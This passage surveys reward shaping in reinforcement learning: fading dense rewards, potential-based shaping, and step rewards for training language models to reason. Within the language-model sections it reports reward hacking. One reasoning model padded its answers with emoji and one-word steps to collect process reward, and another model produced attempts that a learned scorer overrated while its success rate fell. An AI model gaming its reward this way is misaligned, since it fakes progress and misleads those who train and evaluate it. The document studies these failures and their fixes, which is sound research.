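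This theorem applies to the best policies, which an agent may not have found. In the two-action example, the best policy's task return rises from 0.9 to 1 as w passes 0.2, but the softmax agent's task return falls from 0.95 to about 0.9 during the same fade. To rule out such a drop, the agent would have to find the new best policy after every change of weight. In their experiments, Bajaj and colleagues lowered the dense reward's weight every 200 episodes, whether or not the agent had finished adapting.

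### What continued exploration changes

Their remedy for the jump is an entropy term. If the agent maximises its expected reward plus τ times its entropy, the best logit gap in the two-action example is

z = (0.1 − 0.5w)/τ.

The best probability for the better action changes smoothly with w. With τ = 0.1, it is 0.02 at full weight, 0.5 at w = 0.2 and 0.73 when the bonus is gone. The agent never comes near the probability of 0.001 from which recovery was slow.

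The entropy term also removes the bonus's remaining effect when two actions have equal task values. Once the bonus has faded to zero, the best gap between the actions is zero, so the agent returns to choosing each one half the time.

With this protection, the agent takes the better action only 73 per cent of the time, which is not optimal for the task. The designer can lower τ once the bonus has gone, but if τ is low from the start, the policy again changes almost in a jump. With τ = 0.01, the optimal probability of taking the better action rises from 0.08 to 0.92 as w falls from 0.25 to 0.15, so the learner must make most of the change in its policy within a tenth of the fade. Bajaj and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the entropy weight, the learning rate and the size of the fading steps, and got stable training by gradually lowering all three.

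Forcing the agent to take a random action now and then is only a partial substitute. If the agent acts randomly one time in ten, it tries the better action at least 5 per cent of the time, which makes the estimated gradient less noisy. But the exact gradient still contains the factor p(1 − p), because the random actions don't depend on the logits. Forced exploration helps a Q-learning agent more, because each try corrects that action's entry in the Q-table, however rarely the agent would have chosen it.

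### Fading a reward learned from demonstrations

Bajaj and colleagues tested fading on three tasks that reward the agent only for success. In the first, a robot arm has to carry a block to a target. In the second, it has to slide a block to a target out of its reach. In the third, PyFlags, a tank has to capture an opponent's flag while defending its own. The dense reward came from inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward function to demonstrations. The agents trained with PPO, and each result is an average over three runs.

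In both robot-arm tasks, agents with the fading reward outperformed the demonstrator and every comparison method, and their scores mostly rose as the reward faded. In PyFlags, the agent learned to steal the flag about five times per episode but never surpassed the demonstrator. The paper had predicted that if the dense reward favoured guarding the agent's own flag, the agent would have difficulty learning to attack, and fading the reward would not remove the habit of guarding.

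A second method used no extra reward. At each step, either the demonstrator or the agent acted, and the demonstrator's probability of acting fell during training. This worked best in PyFlags, where the agent surpassed the demonstrator once it had full control. It worked badly on the robot arm because a single wrong move, such as opening the gripper, can ruin an attempt. The demonstrator still made about half of the arm's moves when training ended.

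The main comparisons are with other methods for sparse rewards, including the RND novelty bonus, which led to no meaningful learning on any of the three tasks. These comparisons show that the whole procedure can work, but not how much of the gain comes from fading the dense reward. Measuring that would require a comparison with an agent that kept the dense reward until the end of training.

### Faded and unfaded rewards compared

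In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a comparison of that kind for robot arms. Their policies are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and each task consists of several subtasks. A separate network estimates the robot's progress on the current subtask, and this estimate determines the dense reward. The researchers lower the weight of this reward linearly because they think a permanent progress reward may weaken the signal from finishing the task.

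The table gives success rates on ten long tasks. The second column of results is for SAPO, a modified form of PPO. When the robot fails at one subtask, SAPO reduces how much that failure counts against the subtasks it had already completed.

| Reward added to the reward for full success | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| For each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| For progress, at constant weight | 81.8% | 89.0% |
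| For progress, faded | – | 89.6% |

Fading the progress reward raised the success rate by 0.6 percentage points compared with keeping it. With 50 trials on each of ten tasks, that is three more successes in 500, which could easily be chance. A reward for completed subtasks did almost as well without fading. SAPO alone added 9.6 points, so assigning credit more carefully mattered far more here than fading the reward.

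Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, found a clearer benefit from fading. Each of their agents has an upper policy that regularly chooses a subgoal and a lower policy that tries to reach it. As the agent explores, the program builds a graph of the states it has visited. Arrows in the graph show the direction of travel, because a move can be harder to reverse than to make, as when an agent falls off a cliff. A network trained on this graph estimates how easily one state leads to another. The upper policy earns an extra reward for choosing subgoals that are easy to reach, and the lower policy earns one for moving to states from which its subgoal is easy to reach.

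The weight of these rewards stays at zero while the graph still covers little of the world, then rises to 1, stays there, falls back to zero and remains at zero. According to the paper, the rewards aren't potential-based, so they change the problem the agent is solving, and fading them to zero is meant to return the agent to the original task.

The schedule comparison used Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Agents that received the extra rewards at full weight from the start learned more slowly, probably because the early graph was unreliable. Agents that kept a high weight late in training did worse than those whose weight fell. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't give final numbers for each schedule. In the main experiments, which used ten runs of 20,000 episodes, adding the extra rewards to the base method from the schedule comparison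 raised its success rate on Pusher from 0.56 to 0.77.

This design keeps an intermediate reward for the lower policy, which loses reward in proportion to its distance from the subgoal. This term stays at full weight throughout training, so at the end only the upper policy learns from the task reward alone.

### What the fade leaves in the policy

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, state explicitly that fading a reward doesn't undo its earlier effects. Their bonus encourages an agent to repeat the actions that were common in its own best episodes. The program compares how often each action occurs in the ten highest-scoring stored episodes with how often the agent has taken it recently. If the two shares are P and Q, the bonus is proportional to

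2(P − Q)/(P + Q).

An action that makes up 30 per cent of the moves in the best episodes and 20 per cent of the moves in recent episodes gets a bonus of 0.4 before scaling. In the main experiments, these shares do not depend on the state, so an action that was useful in one part of a game gets the same bonus everywhere. The scale of the bonus falls linearly to zero over training.

Since the bonus isn't potential-based, a constant version could change the best policy. Pham and colleagues show that the best policy under a constant bonus loses at most 4βm/(1 − γ) in task return, where β is the scale of the bonus and m is the average size of the task reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this bound is 40m. They also point out that after the bonus fades to zero, the agent's parameters may still differ from those of an agent that never received it. They give no bound on how much worse the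 policy reached by training might be.

The bonus can have a useful or harmful lasting effect, depending on which actions it favoured. Pham and colleagues measure how much better, on average, the actions common in the best episodes are than the policy's usual choice in the states the agent visits. In an idealised update, the bonus helps if this measure is positive and harms if it is negative. The sign matched the bonus's effect in all seven Atari games where that effect was meaningful, after they excluded one game, *James Bond*.

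They also used a running estimate of this kind to switch the bonus on and off during training. On ten games, this raised the median score by 17.4 percentage points of human-level performance over the same learner without the bonus. The switch responds to evidence about the bonus, unlike a schedule, which lowers the bonus at a preset time whether or not it is helping.

Agents trained with the fading bonus scored higher than published PPO results on 36 of 49 games. This comparison supports the method as a whole but can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of fading it.

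### The same final reward by two routes

The clearest way to test whether the training path matters is to train two agents that start with different rewards and end with the same one. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) does this by adding reward terms during training instead of removing them.

They wanted robots that complete a task and also move smoothly or save energy. An agent that receives all these rewards from the start may find that standing still satisfies the second kind, and never learn the task. Their agents therefore train first on the task-related terms alone. When progress levels off, the weight w of the other terms rises to a target value, and the reward becomes

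(1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms.

The comparison agents trained on the final reward mixture from the beginning. In four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, they succeeded in 62.1 per cent of attempts, while agents trained in two stages succeeded in 97.6 per cent. For a mobile robot, averaged over three target weights, success was 52.4 per cent for the comparison agents and 65.8 per cent with two-stage training. These averages cover two learning algorithms and three runs per setting. Both groups finished training on the same reward, so the final reward did not determine how well they did the task.

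Agents can still lose a skill from earlier training if the later reward opposes it strongly enough. In the robot-arm tasks, success fell to nearly zero for both groups at a target weight of 0.75, even for the agents that had first trained on the task terms alone. In the two-action example, the opposing incentive after the fade was only 0.1, and the agent was in a position where it hardly responded.

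Freitag and colleagues also compared abrupt and gradual transitions on five tasks. They changed w to its target of 0.5 either at once or over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps, along a straight line or a cosine curve. Final performance was largely similar, though longer transitions tended to do slightly better. The exact timing of the switch also mattered little, except that 250,000 steps was too early. Even agents that switched then did better than agents trained on the full reward from the start.

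They think a sudden change did little harm because the task terms remain part of the final reward, so the old and new rewards partly favor the same behavior. The same is true when a designer fades F out of R + F, since R is present throughout. But their agents had learned the task before the change. An agent that has learned only from F may have no task reward to learn from when F disappears, and the length of the fade could then matter much more. Their result doesn't show how fast a designer should remove a dense reward.

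The experimenters also tested whether the effects of early training carry forward through the neural networks or through the stored moves from which the agents learn. The program keeps the two kinds of reward for these moves separate so that it can combine them using the current w. In some runs the experimenters reset the networks at the switch, and in others they deleted the stored moves. Both changes made training less stable for a while, but the agents reached similar final performance. The test covered only two tasks, with two runs each. Because w rose slowly over 200,000 steps, the agents also had a period of nearly pure task reward after the reset in which they could relearn what they had lost.

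### Fading a potential

If F is potential-based, the designer doesn't need to fade it to protect the best policy. The designer may still fade it because shaping that is large compared with the task reward can slow learning, or so that the value estimates are right for the task when training ends. The potentials at successive steps must then still cancel during the fade.

The simplest way to fade the reward is to change its weight only between episodes. In an episode with weight w, the reward w[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] is ordinary shaping with the potential wΦ, so the theorem applies to every episode, even if the next one has a different weight.

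Many programs instead lower the weight at every step of training, so it changes in the middle of an episode. The weight must then stay attached to the potential, as it does for any potential that changes during training:

F = γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

Here wₖ is the weight when the agent arrived in s, and wₖ₊₁ is the weight when it arrives in s′. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by the current weight is a mistake, because the agent then loses less on leaving a state than it gained on entering it. The table shows both versions for the four-state chain, where B has potential 2, C has potential 5 and γ is 0.9. The weight is 1 at A, 0.5 at B and 0 from C onwards.

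| Move | Whole reward times current weight | Weight attached to each potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 | 0.9 × 0 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = −1 |
| C to goal | 0 × (−5) = 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 2.925 | 0 |

In the first version, the agent keeps 2.925 in reward that should have been subtracted. The error on each move is γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′), which acts as a bonus for entering a state with a high potential. This bonus grows with the drop in weight from one step to the next. If the weight falls from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the error in the chain is at most 0.0000045 per move, too small to affect a choice between actions that differ by 0.81. The error matters when the fade is fast, the potentials are very large, or the weight drops in a few big steps in the middle of episodes. Reading the weight once at the start of each episode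 avoids it.

Even a correct fade changes the values the agent has to learn. Switching the shaping off abruptly in the chain made a perfect Q-learning agent walk into the wall for a while, but a gradual fade can prevent this. Suppose w falls linearly over N runs and stays fixed within each run, with the same step size of 0.1. The entry for C lags slightly behind its correct value, and this lag passes back to B and A. The entry for going right at A falls at most 58.5/N below 8.1. The entry for walking into the wall is 7.29, so the agent keeps going right throughout the fade if N is about 75 or more.

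A slower fade is safer in the chain, although it did more harm in the two-action example. The shaping in the chain never makes the wrong action the best one, so a longer fade gives the estimates more time to adjust without teaching the agent to prefer the wrong action.

*PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) trains an agent to place capacitors that steady the voltage on a chip. The agent receives the task reward only after placing the last capacitor. A shaping potential rises when capacitors are close to the point where the voltage matters and falls when they crowd together. Its weight decreases along a cosine curve to a small minimum instead of zero. On a 25 by 25 grid, shaping improved the average score from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better. With a different network, it improved the score from −10.53 to −13.34.

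Yang says the 1999 theorem makes this reward safe, but the reward's formula breaks the theorem's condition on final states. Without discounting and with a constant weight β, the agent keeps a bonus of β times the potential of its finished layout, and this can change which layout is best. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a sensible extra reward for the final layout, not only from getting feedback earlier. The weight never reaches zero, so a small part of that bonus remains in the reward when training ends.

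## Language models paid for reasoning steps

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually receives its task reward only at the end, like the agent that places capacitors. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. A program checks the finished answer against the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0, normally without discounting. A policy-gradient method such as PPO then makes the tokens of right answers more probable. If a good solution fails because of a mistake in its last line, the final score counts against every line equally. A process reward adds a score for each reasoning step, usually from a second model trained to judge partial solutions.

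### Paying for every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of process rewards in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a scoring model to rate each step of a reasoning model's solutions. To get training data for the scoring model, they had a language model write eight continuations from each step of many sample solutions, and they labeled a step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. The scoring model learned to predict these labels as a score between 0 and 1. They then trained the reasoning model with PPO on the sum of its step scores plus the final reward.

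The first model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 24.9 per cent of problems on a standard mathematics test before this training and reached 30.6 per cent with the final reward alone. With the step scores added, it solved only 11.2 per cent after the first of five passes through the training problems.

The model had learned to pad its answers. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote a few plausible steps with scores near 1, then a long series of steps containing only a single word or an emoji. These scored between about 0.1 and 0.2 each, and the answer's total return was 146. The reward for a correct answer was only 5, so 42 such steps at 0.12 each gave more reward than solving the problem. The model can keep writing steps, just as the soccer robot can keep touching the ball.

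Rescaling the step scores to a standard range only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after two passes and 12.4 per cent after five. In tests, subtracting a fixed amount for each step still left some artificially padded solutions with higher returns than the original.

### Paying for differences between scores

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. Most steps then get zero reward and poor steps get a negative one, so adding unnecessary steps can't raise the return.

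The second pays the difference between successive scores. If an answer has K steps with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, step k earns rₖ − rₖ₊₁. The last step but one earns its whole score, and the last step earns only the final reward. The sum telescopes:

[r₁ − r₂] + [r₂ − r₃] + … + [r₍K−2₎ − r₍K−1₎] + r₍K−1₎ = r₁.

The table compares this with the plain sum and with potential-based shaping that uses the scores as potentials and sets the potential to 0 before the first step and after the last. All three also add the final reward for a right answer.

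| Step | Score | Plain sum | Difference from the next score | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the second repair, the total no longer grows with the number of steps, but it still includes the first step's score. The return from any later step k likewise includes that step's score, because the differences from step k onwards add up to rₖ. The model therefore has an incentive to write steps that score well, even where they make a right answer less likely. Suppose one opening scores 0.9 and leads to a right answer half the time, while another scores 0.3 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If a right answer is worth 5, the expected return is 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 for the first and 0.3 + 3 = 3.3 for the second, so the opening that is less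 likely to lead to a right answer has the higher return. Potentials for actions, discussed in the section on advice, had the same flaw, and the agent had to add the potential back before choosing an action.

In practice, the differences brought little gain and did no visible harm. The model's most probable answers were correct 30.7 per cent of the time with differences, 30.3 with clipping and 31.4 with both, against 30.6 with the final reward alone. When the model sampled its answers at random, as it does in training, the three variants scored between 28.0 and 28.4 per cent, against 27.1 with the final reward alone. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, combining differences and clipping beat the final reward alone on every measure except the accuracy of one model's most probable answers.

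### Why shaping disappears when whole answers compete

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the potential-based form from the table to conversations. Each turn earns the change in a potential that is 0 at the start and end of the conversation. With γ = 1, these changes add nothing to the conversation's total reward, and the last turn receives the final reward minus whatever the earlier turns have earned.

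This can help only if the learning method looks at when the rewards arrive. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models on reasoning, doesn't do so in its basic form. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token of an answer the same credit,

credit = (answer's total reward − group average) / group's standard deviation.

If potential-based shaping uses γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, each answer's total reward changes from R to R − Φ(prompt). All the answers share the prompt, so the group average also falls by Φ(prompt) and the standard deviation doesn't change. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the prompt's potential is 0.3, the totals become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and every answer is still 0.5 above or below it.

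Each sample's update is therefore the same with or without this intermediate reward, whereas in the chain of four states shaping left only the average update unchanged. A designer could remove the reward at any point in training without changing the model.

To get any use from a step score, a GRPO-style method has to give different tokens of the same answer different credit.

### Dividing the final score among the tokens

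A designer can spread the existing reward over the answer instead of adding a new one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for models whose final score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to its internal summary of the answer. A token with attention weight α receives αr, where r is the final score. The weights add up to 1, so the tokens together receive r.

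Their proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged treats the method as potential-based shaping. They start from the original final score and add the tokens' shares to it. The potential of a partial answer is

Φ = r × (sum of the attention weights so far),

so each new token raises it by αr, which is the token's reward.

Unlike the potential in the 1999 theorem, this one equals r instead of 0 at the end of the answer. The total reward is therefore 2r, which can change the best policy only if there is a KL penalty. Chan and colleagues also use a weighted average of the two rewards, which keeps the total at r.

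The second difference matters more. Both r and the attention weights are computed from the finished answer, so the potential of a partial answer depends on tokens the model has not written yet. Suppose a model has written half an answer and can finish it in two ways. The first ending gives a score of 1, with 80 per cent of the attention on the half already written. The second gives a score of 0.6, with 30 per cent on that half. The first answer is better, but its remaining tokens receive a total reward of only 0.2, compared with 0.42 for the second. A learner that credits each token with the rewards that follow it would therefore prefer the second ending. The corrected novelty bonuses required that a bonus never depend on later actions, which rules this out.

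The total reward still ranks finished answers correctly, so the method is safe for a learner that compares whole answers, but such a learner gains nothing from having the reward spread over the reasoning steps.

The experiments used PPO, which does take the timing of rewards into account. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
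|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, the model trained with attention-based rewards matched the best performance of the model trained on a single final score in fewer than half as many training steps. On dialogue, spreading the score evenly across tokens gave most of the gain, even though it adds no information about which tokens matter. When the experimenters forced the film reviews to be longer, training on a single final score often failed, while training with every form of spreading stayed stable. *SCAR* (2025) later criticised attention as only a rough guide to a token's importance and instead divided the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each piece of text according to what it adds to the whole.

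### What step rewards cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, asked whether step rewards justify the computing they require. They cut each answer into six segments and had the model write several continuations from each of the five cuts. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the value of the text up to that cut, and each segment's extra credit is the change in value from its start to its end. In the terms used for the chain, this is shaping with the policy's own values as potentials, where only the immediate reward counts.

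With four continuations per cut, 91 per cent of the text the model generated was used to estimate values. The same number of tokens allowed 50 updates with the step reward and 584 without it. The table shows the step reward's effect on accuracy, in percentage points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| What is equal | Four continuations | One continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 | – |
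| Tokens generated | −14.9 | −6.8 |
| Training time, stopping when the step-reward run has used its tokens | −7.8 | −2.2 |
| Training time, letting the step-reward run go on longer | −3.3 | −1.1 |

The last row comes from a separate study with longer answers, and its −1.1 is small enough to be due to chance. A linear regression on the model's internal activations can predict the values without the continuations, but the two versions of this method were still 0.7 and 1.2 points behind at equal training time.

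In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues measured whether the part of each update that comes from step credit points in the direction that raises accuracy. Throughout training, the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when they gave step credit a high weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent, and the policy became more random and moved much further from the original model. With a low weight, accuracy was within 3 points of that from training on the final reward alone. A step reward that favours the right changes throughout training can therefore still make the policy much worse if its weight is too high.

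Most of these results are for small models, but in 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no step reward beat the final score either. Other researchers have reported large gains. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that Setlur and colleagues raised accuracy by 8 per cent and efficiency five- to sixfold by using a second policy to measure how much progress each step makes. The amount of computation also depends on how a step's value is estimated. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method, GRPO-VPS, that looks up the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. This avoids sampling continuations, which took the most computation in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

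### Fading the step reward, or keeping it away from the final policy

Some researchers use step rewards early in training and reduce them later. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trains a model to answer questions using retrieved documents, with extra rewards for the quality of its reasoning that lose weight as training proceeds. The schedule chosen for reducing the weight ranked first or second on every set of questions. A constant weight was stable but did less well, and a linear fade did worst, with an average score for exactly correct answers 2.35 points lower. The paper suggests that the linear fade withdrew the reward too early. That explanation is doubtful, because a schedule called fast decay was among those that did better.

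Training can also fail without the extra rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a model that used tools to answer questions. When the reward measured only how well the model's answer matched the correct one, training collapsed and the model called its tools over and over. The experimenters stopped the run after about 600 steps. Runs with extra reward terms did not collapse, and they did better when a gate tied those terms to a correct answer and adapted during training.

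Giving the bonus only for right answers prevents the model from collecting reward through the bonus alone, but it can still change which policy is best. Suppose a right answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.6 for style, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with no bonus earns 0.9 on average, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time with the full bonus earns 0.96.

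Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, keep the step reward away from the final policy instead. They work with models that carry out household tasks in a text world or shop on a simulated website. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. A copy of the current model trains for three updates on step rewards.
2. The copy attempts the tasks, and the program replaces the step rewards on these attempts with the final task reward.
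3. The original model trains for three updates on the final reward, using its own attempts for seven eighths of the data and the copy's most successful attempts for the rest.

The next cycle starts from the original model, and the copy's parameters are not used again. As in PIES, the intermediate reward affects the learner's experience but not the reward used to train the final policy.

The step rewards came from a network trained so that its scores for an attempt add up to the final reward. If they added up exactly, training on their sum would be the same as training on the final reward. In the shopping task, a model trained on these scores alone succeeded more often at first, then less often. Its total score kept rising even as its success rate fell, because it had learned to produce attempts that the network overrated.

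With GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method raised success on the shopping task from 65.1 to 70.6 per cent and on the household tasks from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent. The comparison with plain GRPO doesn't account for the extra computing needed to train the copies. A fairer comparison is with a version that differs only in training the copy on the final reward, which reached 64.1 per cent on the shopping task. The step reward therefore seems to contribute about 6 points there, but this is an average over only three runs, whose results differed by nearly as much.

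The choice of attempts mattered far more. When the original model learned from randomly chosen attempts by the copy instead of the most successful ones, the success rate fell to 12.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues think this happened because most early attempts fail, and learning from another policy's failures makes training unstable.

### Whether habits outlast the reward

If a step reward has trained the model directly, the final reward may or may not undo the resulting habits once the step reward is removed. Here too, a policy that almost never tries the better action recovers slowly. Suppose a model trained with GRPO has learned to pad its answers and leaves out the padding only once in 1,000 answers. A group of eight then contains an unpadded answer less than 1 per cent of the time. In all the other groups every answer is padded, so comparing them can't teach the model to stop. Even a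 mixed group teaches the model nothing if its answers are all right or all wrong, because they then all get zero credit.

If padding makes no difference to whether the answer is right, the final reward doesn't favour removing it at all. A KL penalty towards the original model can supply the missing incentive. Under such a penalty with strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

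(its probability under the original model) × exp(R/β).

With a penalty for departing from the original model, two answers with the same reward R keep the relative probability they had in that model, so a habit that was rare there should become rare again. Gao and colleagues trained with this penalty, but Singh and colleagues did not use one in their main experiments. If the designer starts a new stage of training and measures the penalty from the model that already has the habit, the penalty instead helps preserve the habit.

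A direct test would train one copy of a model with step rewards and then without them, train another copy on the final reward throughout, and compare the two after equal computing. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) does something close to the first half of this test. It trains a model to reason in the language of the question, and in the first phase the model is rewarded for using the right language even if its answer is wrong. Accuracy stayed low, while language quality rose to nearly 100 per cent among the wrong answers that received some reward. These answers received between 44 and 82 per cent of all the reward. The second phase continues training but no longer rewards wrong answers for using the right language.

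Accuracy did not fall in the long run. The two kinds of reinforcement learning in the study reached 60.5 and 60.1 per cent, and both nearly eliminated answers that never end, which had previously made up 21.1 per cent of the non-English answers. But correct answers still earn credit for using the language in the second phase, so the result can't show whether the model would keep using it without any reward.

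Earlier rewards can also affect how a model learns later, even if its behaviour at the time shows no sign of this. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical models on a simple two-turn game. In each pair, one model's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same sequence of rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task, and in every pair the model whose answers had affected its rewards learned faster. Models that had received no reward signal learned about as fast as those whose rewards didn't depend on their answers. Schulz notes that an ordinary evaluation before the new task may not reveal the difference.

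The experiment suggests that two models may have the same accuracy when a designer removes a step reward but then learn from the final reward at different speeds. However, the experiment used small models and didn't involve an intermediate reward.
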